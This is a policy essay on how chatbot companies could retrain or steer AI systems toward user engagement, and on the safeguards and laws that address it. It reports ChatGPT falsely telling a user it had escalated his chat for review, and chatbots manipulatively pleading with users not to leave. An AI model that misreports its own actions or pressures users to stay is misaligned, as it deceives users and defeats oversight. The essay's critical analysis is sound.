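A review before each launch also misses changes between launches. In January 2026 OpenAI rewrote the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational. The same month it shortened its reasoning model's thinking time after observing that users preferred faster replies. It accidentally reduced the longest of the affected settings too, and corrected that error 25 days later. Neither change is evidence of repurposing, but a company could make a chatbot much clingier in the same way, without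 releasing a new model. The review therefore needs to cover changes to prompts and settings.

Monitoring can catch some of what reviewers miss, but it helps only if someone acts on the results. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words from a case in which ChatGPT convinced a user, Allan Brooks, that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these chats, yet the delusions continued for nearly a month. This suggests that OpenAI had the means to notice the problem, though it doesn't establish that the company was running those tools on Brooks's conversation at the time.

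When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it said it was escalating the conversation for internal review and that his distress had already triggered a critical flag. Adler describes these as false promises, which means people cannot audit a chatbot's safeguards by asking it about them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, a rule called "No other objectives" bars models from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". In one example, a user on the free plan needs help with e-mails and simple coding, has little money and wonders about upgrading. A good reply compares the plans and explains that the free one may be enough, while telling the user to "definitely upgrade" breaks the rule.

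The rule has what OpenAI calls root authority, so users, developers and even OpenAI's own system messages can't override it. In October 2025, OpenAI added another root rule, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. It applies even if someone sees the chatbot as a companion.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also applies the revenue rule to training. The company says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is close to a promise not to repurpose the chatbot's training, but it is considerably weaker because OpenAI decides which time is beneficial.

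A rule about a model's goals also doesn't govern how the company chooses between models. The GPT-4o version that did best on return visits could have done so without any goal of keeping users. The Spec doesn't cover the whole product either, as OpenAI points out. Notifications, message limits and ad placement can all raise usage while the model follows every rule.

Companies that build on OpenAI's models have more freedom, since the revenue rule covers only OpenAI and other providers of language models. A car dealer may run a sales bot, as in one of the Spec's examples, and a companion app could presumably instruct its character to mention a paid plan. An instruction to make lonely users feel guilty for leaving would conflict with the rule on real-world ties, which developers can't override. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, because people expect a dealer's bot to sell cars but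 don't expect a companion to make them feel guilty for ending a conversation.

OpenAI tests how well its models follow its Model Spec with Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios it released in March 2026. The tests cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. The company reports broad improvement over time, though a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. It acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

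A handful of examples can show that a model understands a rule but can't rule out occasional violations. If a model pushes an unnecessary upgrade in 5% of relevant conversations, the chance that $n$ tests show no violations is $0.95^n$. That is 77% for five tests, and it takes 59 tests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. An outsider could run a larger test by writing several hundred versions of the upgrade question, half from people who need the paid plan and half from people who don't. If a new model recommended the paid plan to the second group more often than its predecessor did, it would be reasonable to ask OpenAI why.

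The commitment about training is much harder to check without the company's records, because a model that behaves perfectly in the upgrade test could still have been trained in a way that favoured longer conversations.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a substantial revision on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision also covers how a model should use memories and other context to work out what someone wants.

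The new text distinguishes more explicitly between what people want now and what they would want after some thought. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences the user has overlooked, but not to treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. The model could therefore point out to Ruth that she has asked the same question four nights in a row, but it shouldn't refuse to discuss the man for her own good.

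This is better guidance than a bare ban on upselling, though harder to test. Mowshowitz thinks the old and new versions are similar in practice, since the most important prohibitions are unchanged, and complains that many of the new examples are too easy to show what a model should do in difficult cases. That is a serious weakness for anyone checking how a model handles engagement, because the difficult cases there are slightly helpful replies that strongly hold the user's attention.

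The revision also moved a rule about controlling side effects from root to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. This change is unrelated to engagement, but OpenAI can demote any root rule the same way, by editing the document. Publishing the Spec lets outsiders compare versions and see when a promise has changed, though it doesn't prevent such edits.

Anthropic's constitution, its public account of how its Claude models should act and why, relies less on rules of this kind. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wrote that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they benefit and not out of compulsion. Anthropic accepted reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and said it didn't want Claude to value the company's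 commercial success for its own sake.

Reflection is a better standard than approval or return visits, and it is close to the "reflective self" in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. A set of prompts isn't enough to test it, and researchers would need to ask users weeks later whether they were glad they had relied on Claude. Anthropic, like OpenAI, can revise its own document, and a statement about Claude's character doesn't show which usage figures the company consults when it chooses a model.

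### Data separation, company status and outside assessors

A company can keep scores for distress or dependence away from its growth teams by storing them separately, letting only a few systems read them, and logging every access. This is the most direct protection against using a score to time an offer or a "we miss you" message, because the marketing software never receives the score. OpenAI's stated limits on its safety summaries follow the same principle, but a statement of intended use is a weaker protection than software that blocks access.

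Even when safety data is strictly separated, the growth team's models can infer some of it from other records. Suppose the growth team can't see that Ruth scored 0.34 for emotional reliance, but its records show that ChatGPT suggested she take a break. A model that predicts who will cancel can learn almost as much from that suggestion as from the score. It might also infer her loneliness from her messages or the hours when she writes. An auditor should therefore check which data the growth team's models use, including traces of protective actions, as well as who can open the safety database.

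Separation would make the chatbot less safe if it kept product teams from learning when an update makes users more dependent. These teams can usually work with aggregate figures for each version, such as the share of conversations that show signs of dependence, without learning which users were involved. Senior managers can still end the separation, as Crisis Text Line's board did in part when it approved sharing conversations with Loris.

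Public-benefit status is a much looser safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The directors can therefore accept lower revenue for users' sake, but the status doesn't require them to use particular reward signals or release a particular model. OpenAI already had this status when Brockman told staff that time-discounted revenue would be its most important metric.

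Outside assessors with inside access could be more useful, because they can read records that behavioural tests can't reach. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations may publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

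It isn't clear that either company's arrangement covers engagement objectives. METR is best known for measuring how much work models can do on their own, and Apollo for testing whether models deceive their developers. Neither would normally ask why one version of a chatbot got more return visits than another. To help against repurposing, these agreements would have to cover reward weights, retention targets, A/B test results and the versions the company rejected.

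Outside assessors can expose a change of objective but can't reverse it. They also depend on the company for access, so their independence is strongest when ending the agreement would embarrass the company. This offers some protection at a company whose customers and staff follow such news, but very little at a small companion app.

### When someone else controls the model

None of these safeguards is reliable once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who downloads them can train the model on a new objective. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, which it described as suitable for teams that want to run and customise models on their own systems. A company could fine-tune one of them on replies that kept users talking, and the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec could not prevent it.

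Retuning a model can take little data, as Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth tuning showed, and Chai already starts its training from an open DeepSeek model. The original developer may have reviewed the model carefully before publishing it, but that review did not cover the retuned version.

Keeping the weights private prevents this kind of retraining, but a companion app can still request many drafts from a closed model and show the one that its own reward model predicts will keep the user longest. As with manipulative farewells, this selection can make a rare kind of reply common in what users see. The closed model still behaves as before, so a test of single drafts would miss the change.

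The provider could ban this in its terms and look for apps that request many drafts of the same message. The test would be imperfect because many developers also request several drafts to choose the most accurate answer, and the provider can see the requests but not the score used to choose a draft.

A similar problem exists inside the company that made the model. Its managers can raise a cap, lower a floor, overrule a review, rewrite a public rule or end an assessor's access. Even so, safeguards are worth having, because each of these acts requires a decision that someone might question, while drift can happen without one. Safeguards protect users best when the people who can switch them off aren't responsible for usage or revenue.

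The table assumes that the company applies each safeguard honestly. "Prevent" means the safeguard can stop the change before it affects users, and "detect" means the safeguard can only reveal the change.

| Safeguard | Labels or weights shift towards engagement | A safety score triggers a commercial action | Usage decides which model to release | Another company retrains the model or selects its replies |
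|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on all user signals | Prevent large losses of welfare | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Welfare floor in training | Prevent measured harm below the floor | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Label filter | Prevent errors that someone anticipated | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Behaviour review before release | Detect the results | No effect | Prevent, for faults it tests | No effect |
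| Monitoring after release | Detect the results | No effect | Detect the results | No effect |
| Published commitments | Detect, with company records | No effect | Detect, with company records | No effect |
| Separate safety data | Prevent the use of those scores as labels | Prevent, unless traces leak | No effect | No effect |
| Public-benefit status | No effect by itself | No effect by itself | No effect by itself | No effect |
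| Outside assessors with inside access | Detect, if in scope | Detect, if in scope | Detect, if in scope | No effect |

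## Laws, regulators and courts

Laws still apply when a company drops its own safeguards. But most chatbot laws cover what the company displays, what the chatbot may say or what the company does with personal data. Few cover what a company trains its models to do or how it chooses between versions, which is where alignment techniques are repurposed. A company can therefore often comply while still optimizing for engagement.

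| Law | Status | Whom it protects | Maximum penalty | Does it ban training for engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | No |
| California SB 1119 | Signed; most duties start in July 2027 | Under-18s | $15,000 per affected child | No |
| New York Article 47 | In force since November 2025 | All users | $15,000 a day | No |
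| New York Article 48 | Signed; starts in January 2027 | Under-18s | $25,000 per violation | No, only some of the resulting replies |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Everyone in the EU | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | No, only harmful manipulation |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force since 2018 | Everyone in the EU | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | No, but it limits the data |
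| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft published in December 2025 | Users in China | Suspension of the service | It bans dependence as a design goal |

### Notices, reminders and time limits

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) is the text of SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. It covers AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, for example by maintaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, simple voice assistants and most video-game characters. Its coverage of general assistants is unclear. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that people can disagree about when repeated contact becomes a "sustained" relationship.

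Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. That interval is so long that a teenager who sent 20 messages every evening for a month, as Ruth does in the invented example, would never see a reminder.

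New York's Article 47 requires companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol and to regularly notify users that they are talking to a machine. A system counts as a companion if it remembers earlier sessions to personalise engagement, asks unprompted emotional questions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining companion chatbot*). Because a system must meet all three criteria, a company could try to escape the law by removing the unprompted questions.

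California's SB 1119 goes much further for children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Newsom signed it in September 2026 with OpenAI's support, and that it is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits a child's chats by default to one hour per session and two hours per day. It also requires notifications and most memory of earlier conversations to be off by default. Only a parent can change these settings.

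Two-hour daily limits on children's chatbot use weaken the incentive to train for engagement, because a company can't gain from use beyond the limit. It could still train the chatbot to keep children using it for the full two hours every day.

As written, SB 1119 also seems to leave California with no break-reminder requirement for children in the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder, but its own reminder rules start on 1 July 2027. The deletion has no delayed date, and California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them.

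### What a chatbot may say

From July 2027, companies that let children in California use their chatbots must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbots from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, or asking for purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship. The measures must also cover excessive flattery, expressions of romantic interest, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

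A public prosecutor can seek up to \$5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and \$15,000 for an intentional one. If a company negligently let its chatbot pressure 10,000 children to stay when they tried to leave, it could owe up to \$50 million. Families can also sue, but only over actual harm. Emotional harm has to amount to serious distress, so a child who merely stayed up an hour later would have no claim.

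New York's Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, has a similar list but no "reasonable measures" qualification. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve unsafe features, including flattery, emotional appeals, and replies implying that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. It applies to nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, except those limited to tasks such as customer service. A company must check users' ages or remove the features for everyone.

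One of the twelve is an unprompted question about the user's emotions that goes beyond a direct response. If a teenager mentions a terrible day at school and the chatbot asks whether she feels safe there, the question may break the law. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who found it "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, opposed the bill. So did the Business Council, a New York business group, which argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would effectively have kept minors away from useful educational tools.

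A major advantage of rules about outputs is that nobody has to prove why the chatbot said something. If it pleads with a user who says goodbye, the company is responsible whether or not engagement training caused the pleading. But like the filter in Williams and colleagues' experiment, these rules cover only the faults that someone anticipated.

The EU's AI Act has a more general ban, which also protects adults. Article 5 prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead the person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Distorting the person's behaviour can be either the system's objective or its effect, which makes the regulator's job easier. But companies could still argue that their techniques weren't "purposefully"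 manipulative or deceptive.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, even the most effective farewell kept people for less than two minutes. But the Act's recitals count harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could point to months of lost sleep. Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on that list, so a company would surely argue that the ban doesn't cover it.

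The European Commission hopes to address addictive design and dark patterns (designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make) in a Digital Fairness Act. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the plan doesn't yet bind any chatbot company.

### Reusing what a company learned for safety

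Data law is the best existing tool against one kind of repurposing, in which a safety score triggers a sale. Under the GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation*, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use would affect people and what safeguards exist.

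Suppose a company gives Ruth a score of 0.34 for emotional reliance so that it can suggest she take a break, then shares the score with its marketing team. The two purposes are nearly opposite, and she would hardly expect the second. The score reveals something intimate about her, and using it for marketing could deepen a habit that worries the company's own safety staff. If the score also counts as health data, the company needs explicit consent or another narrow justification, and a clause buried in the sign-up terms wouldn't be enough.

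The principle protects only personal data. Facebook said its analysis of teenagers' moods was anonymous and aggregated, and truly anonymous findings fall outside the GDPR even if an advertiser finds them useful.

Data regulators tend to punish companies for how they handle personal data, as Italy's action against Luka, the maker of Replika, shows. In February 2023, the Italian authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing the data, had explained the processing poorly and had no effective age check. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model. The fine was significant for a small company, but the authority didn't base it on whether Replika made people emotionally dependent.

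California applies a looser version of purpose limitation to adults' data. Its privacy act requires companies to use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. SB 1119 will give children stronger protection. Companies may not sell what they learn from a child's chats, and may use it only as far as necessary to provide the requested service, keep people safe, comply with the law, or defend legal claims.

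This restriction may affect training more than any other part of the statute. A company that trained a reward model on children's chats to lengthen conversations would have to argue that longer conversations were necessary to "provide or maintain" the service. That argument is weak, but the company wouldn't need it if it first removed identifying details from the chats.

New York's Article 48 bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters if it obtained the information more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. At the signing, Governor Hochul said chatbots would no longer be able to keep such information, but the text restricts only its use.

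The rule also has no exception for safety. On a plain reading, it would stop ChatGPT from using OpenAI's safety summaries in later conversations with the teenagers who may need them most. California avoided this problem by excluding information necessary for a child's safety from its definition of memory. New York's attorney general can issue rules under the Act, and this problem would be a good one to address first.

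### Laws that come close to the objective

An early version of California's SB 243 would have required reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards, the principle behind slot machines, or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That wording would have covered chatbots that end every message with a question. Trade associations including CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill while it contained this clause, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. CalMatters' amendment history shows that a duty to disclose that a chatbot is artificial replaced the clause.

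James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media told Newsday that the law had been "heavily watered down after major Big Tech industry pressure". The sequence of events fits that account but doesn't establish why legislators dropped the clause. The clause would have applied only to the chatbot's behaviour, leaving the company free to train it with any reward.

A companion bill, AB 1064, was closer to the research, and a California Legislature analysis of it cited Williams and colleagues' experiment. One version of the bill covered companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause a child to form a harmful ongoing emotional attachment. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) quotes the bill's sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, saying it targeted "addictive engagement". Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared that such broad restrictions could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

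The nearest surviving American rule is in New York's Article 48, which prohibits outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". The wording is awkward because optimisation happens in training or in the choice between drafts, not in a single output. The rule also depends on the company's own guardrails, so a company with no guardrail against pressing users to stay when they say goodbye could argue that its chatbot had overridden nothing.

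In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft prohibits providers from designing these services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction and dependence. It also requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave.

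The Chinese draft describes repurposing more directly than the other texts, but it may be easy to evade. Product teams usually write down "retention" or "engaging content" as a goal, as Nie and colleagues did at Meta, rather than "dependence", and can say with some justification that they didn't intend to make users dependent. The draft's effect would depend largely on whether the regulator treated a goal of longer conversations as a goal of dependence once the company knew that some users were becoming dependent.

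### Regulators and lawsuits

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent company, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm. An auditor with inside access would ask similar questions. The Commission used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Such an inquiry doesn't impose any rules on how companies train their models.

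Private lawsuits can also force companies to produce internal records, and several allege that engagement-driven design caused a death. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed a sexual and romantic attachment to one of its characters. The company argued that the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge declined to rule at that early stage that the output was speech, and let most of the case proceed.

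Another suit, filed in Texas in December 2024, listed features that made the characters seem human. According to Rijo, these included typing indicators, deliberate pauses, and a voice that said "um". None of these features improves the answers, though a company could argue that people who choose to talk to a fictional character want it to be lifelike.

In January 2026, Character.AI settled five lawsuits over teenage suicides, according to Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026). As a result, no jury decided whether designing a chatbot for engagement makes it a defective product, and no trial made the company's records public.

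Adam Raine's parents make a similar claim against OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. In its 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had misused the product in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a person can keep returning to a chatbot that repeatedly recommends a helpline.

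Regulators sometimes prefer claims that are simpler to prove. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot posing as a licensed psychiatrist. Nobody has to examine a reward model to determine whether the chatbot claimed to have a licence.

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection in October 2026, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". This suggests that the lawsuits and new rules had an effect, but not how much they contributed compared with ordinary business problems.

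Character.AI's most sensitive asset is its users' conversations, which come from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million that belong to registered minors. A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of these conversations (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). The court appointed a monitor to review the proposed sale (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) traces the first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, to the investment firm Octave Advisors and reports that the bidder was a day old when Character.AI chose it.

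Dent (2026) reported on 3 December that Character.AI had reached a deal to sell what was left of its brand. Novara Media puts the price of the app and its data at \$32 million, with another \$20 million from Disney for intellectual property.

People wrote those messages to a friend, a lover or a supposed therapist. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes one of the company's therapist characters promising a tester that everything would stay "just between you and me". Jones wants the court to pause the sale of both the chats and the models until it knows how the company built the models. That is sensible because, as with Loris, deleting the chats wouldn't erase what the models had learned from them. The attorneys general also warn that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary restrictions on minors' access (Illinois Attorney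 General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

### Three test cases

The table applies these laws to three hypothetical cases: a reward model trained on conversation length, a distress score that triggers a subscription discount, and a chatbot's goodbye message such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" No court has ruled on them, so the entries are interpretations of the laws' wording.

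| User | Conversation-length reward | Distress discount | Guilt-inducing goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in California, from July 2027 | Allowed, unless it uses identifiable chats | Probably unlawful | Company must take reasonable measures against it |
| Child in New York, from January 2027 | Allowed | Unlawful only in some circumstances | Unlawful |
| Adult in California | Allowed | Doubtful under privacy law | Allowed |
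| Adult in New York | Allowed | Allowed, unless deceptive or unfair | Allowed |
| Adult in the EU | Allowed, with a lawful basis for using the chats | Probably unlawful without explicit consent | Unlawful only if significant harm is likely |
| User in China, under the draft | Unlawful if dependence is the goal | Unlawful if it manipulates the user | Probably unlawful |

The reward model is the root of the problem and the least regulated of the three. SB 1119 addresses it indirectly, by requiring a risk assessment of a chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation" before each new or substantially modified version. A careful assessor would ask what the reward measures. SB 1119 also requires independent audits from 2029, but exempts companies with less than \$500 million in annual revenue until 2032. By a count that Rijo cites, consumers had spent only \$221 million in total on all companion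 apps by July 2025. OpenAI and Meta would therefore need audits before 2032, but hardly any company that makes only companion apps would.

Whether New York's Article 48 covers the distress discount depends on when the company makes the offer, because the article restricts the use of old information during a conversation. If the chatbot offers a teenager a discount ten minutes after she says she feels hopeless, the information is too recent for the twelve-hour rule to apply. If the company e-mails the offer the next morning, the information is from an earlier session, but the offer arguably isn't part of a conversation. California's rule avoids both gaps because it limits what the company may do with a child's data at any time. If the user is an adult in either state, a company that had promised to use distress scores only for safety could also face a claim of deception.

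New York law clearly covers chatbots that plead with users not to leave, because pleading is an emotional appeal and implies that the chatbot has feelings. Curiosity hooks such as "One more thing before you go" are harder to regulate because they contain no emotion and claim no relationship, yet they were the most effective tactic. California's ban on discouraging breaks might cover them. If companies respond to these laws by replacing guilt with curiosity, children could find it even harder to leave.

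Ruth is an adult, so a chatbot could lawfully send her any of these farewells in either state. She might still benefit if a company applied the children's rules to everyone to avoid checking ages.

### Should the law regulate objectives directly?

The curiosity hook is a good argument for regulating the training objective. A law that bans particular phrases will always lag behind a training process that can try thousands of others, but banning the reward removes the pressure to find them. Objectives can also be easier to prove than intentions, because companies usually write down how they define labels, weight signals and choose releases. Chai and Meta published these details voluntarily.

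Engagement is much harder to define. A law against any signal that increases retention would ban Chai's regeneration label, which was in effect a measure of quality, while a law that banned only the use of conversation length would let a company switch to hearts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a similar objection to California's new social media law, Lecher reports. It argued that the law's definition of "addictive features" was broad enough to shut under-16s out of social media altogether.

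Regulators can test from outside how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye, but they need the company's code, logs and cooperation to inspect the reward used in training. A ban on engagement rewards would miss decisions about which model to release, so the law would have to cover those as well. It would also have to cover gradual drift toward engagement, which may leave no written objective to find.

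Free speech protections are a serious obstacle to regulation in the United States, though perhaps less so for rules about training objectives than for rules about outputs. New York's ban on flattery and personal opinions invites a constitutional challenge because it restricts what a chatbot may say, while a rule about reward signals applies whatever the chatbot says. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the curation of social media feeds under a platform's own content standards as protected expression, but left open how the First Amendment applies to algorithms that respond only to what users do. A reward model trained on whether people keep typing is fairly similar to those algorithms. A company could argue that choosing a lively personality for its chatbot is an editorial decision, and a court might agree.

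A duty to keep records would avoid much of this. The law could require a company to log which signals it rewards, how much weight each has, and which versions it rejected and why, and to show these logs to an auditor. A company that rewarded use would have to produce evidence that users were no worse off. Lawmakers could then reserve bans for narrow cases that are easy to define, such as rewarding a reply because it kept a user chatting just after they said goodbye. California has already created the audits this would need, but the statute directs auditors to check compliance with its existing rules, none of which covers what the chatbot's reward measures.
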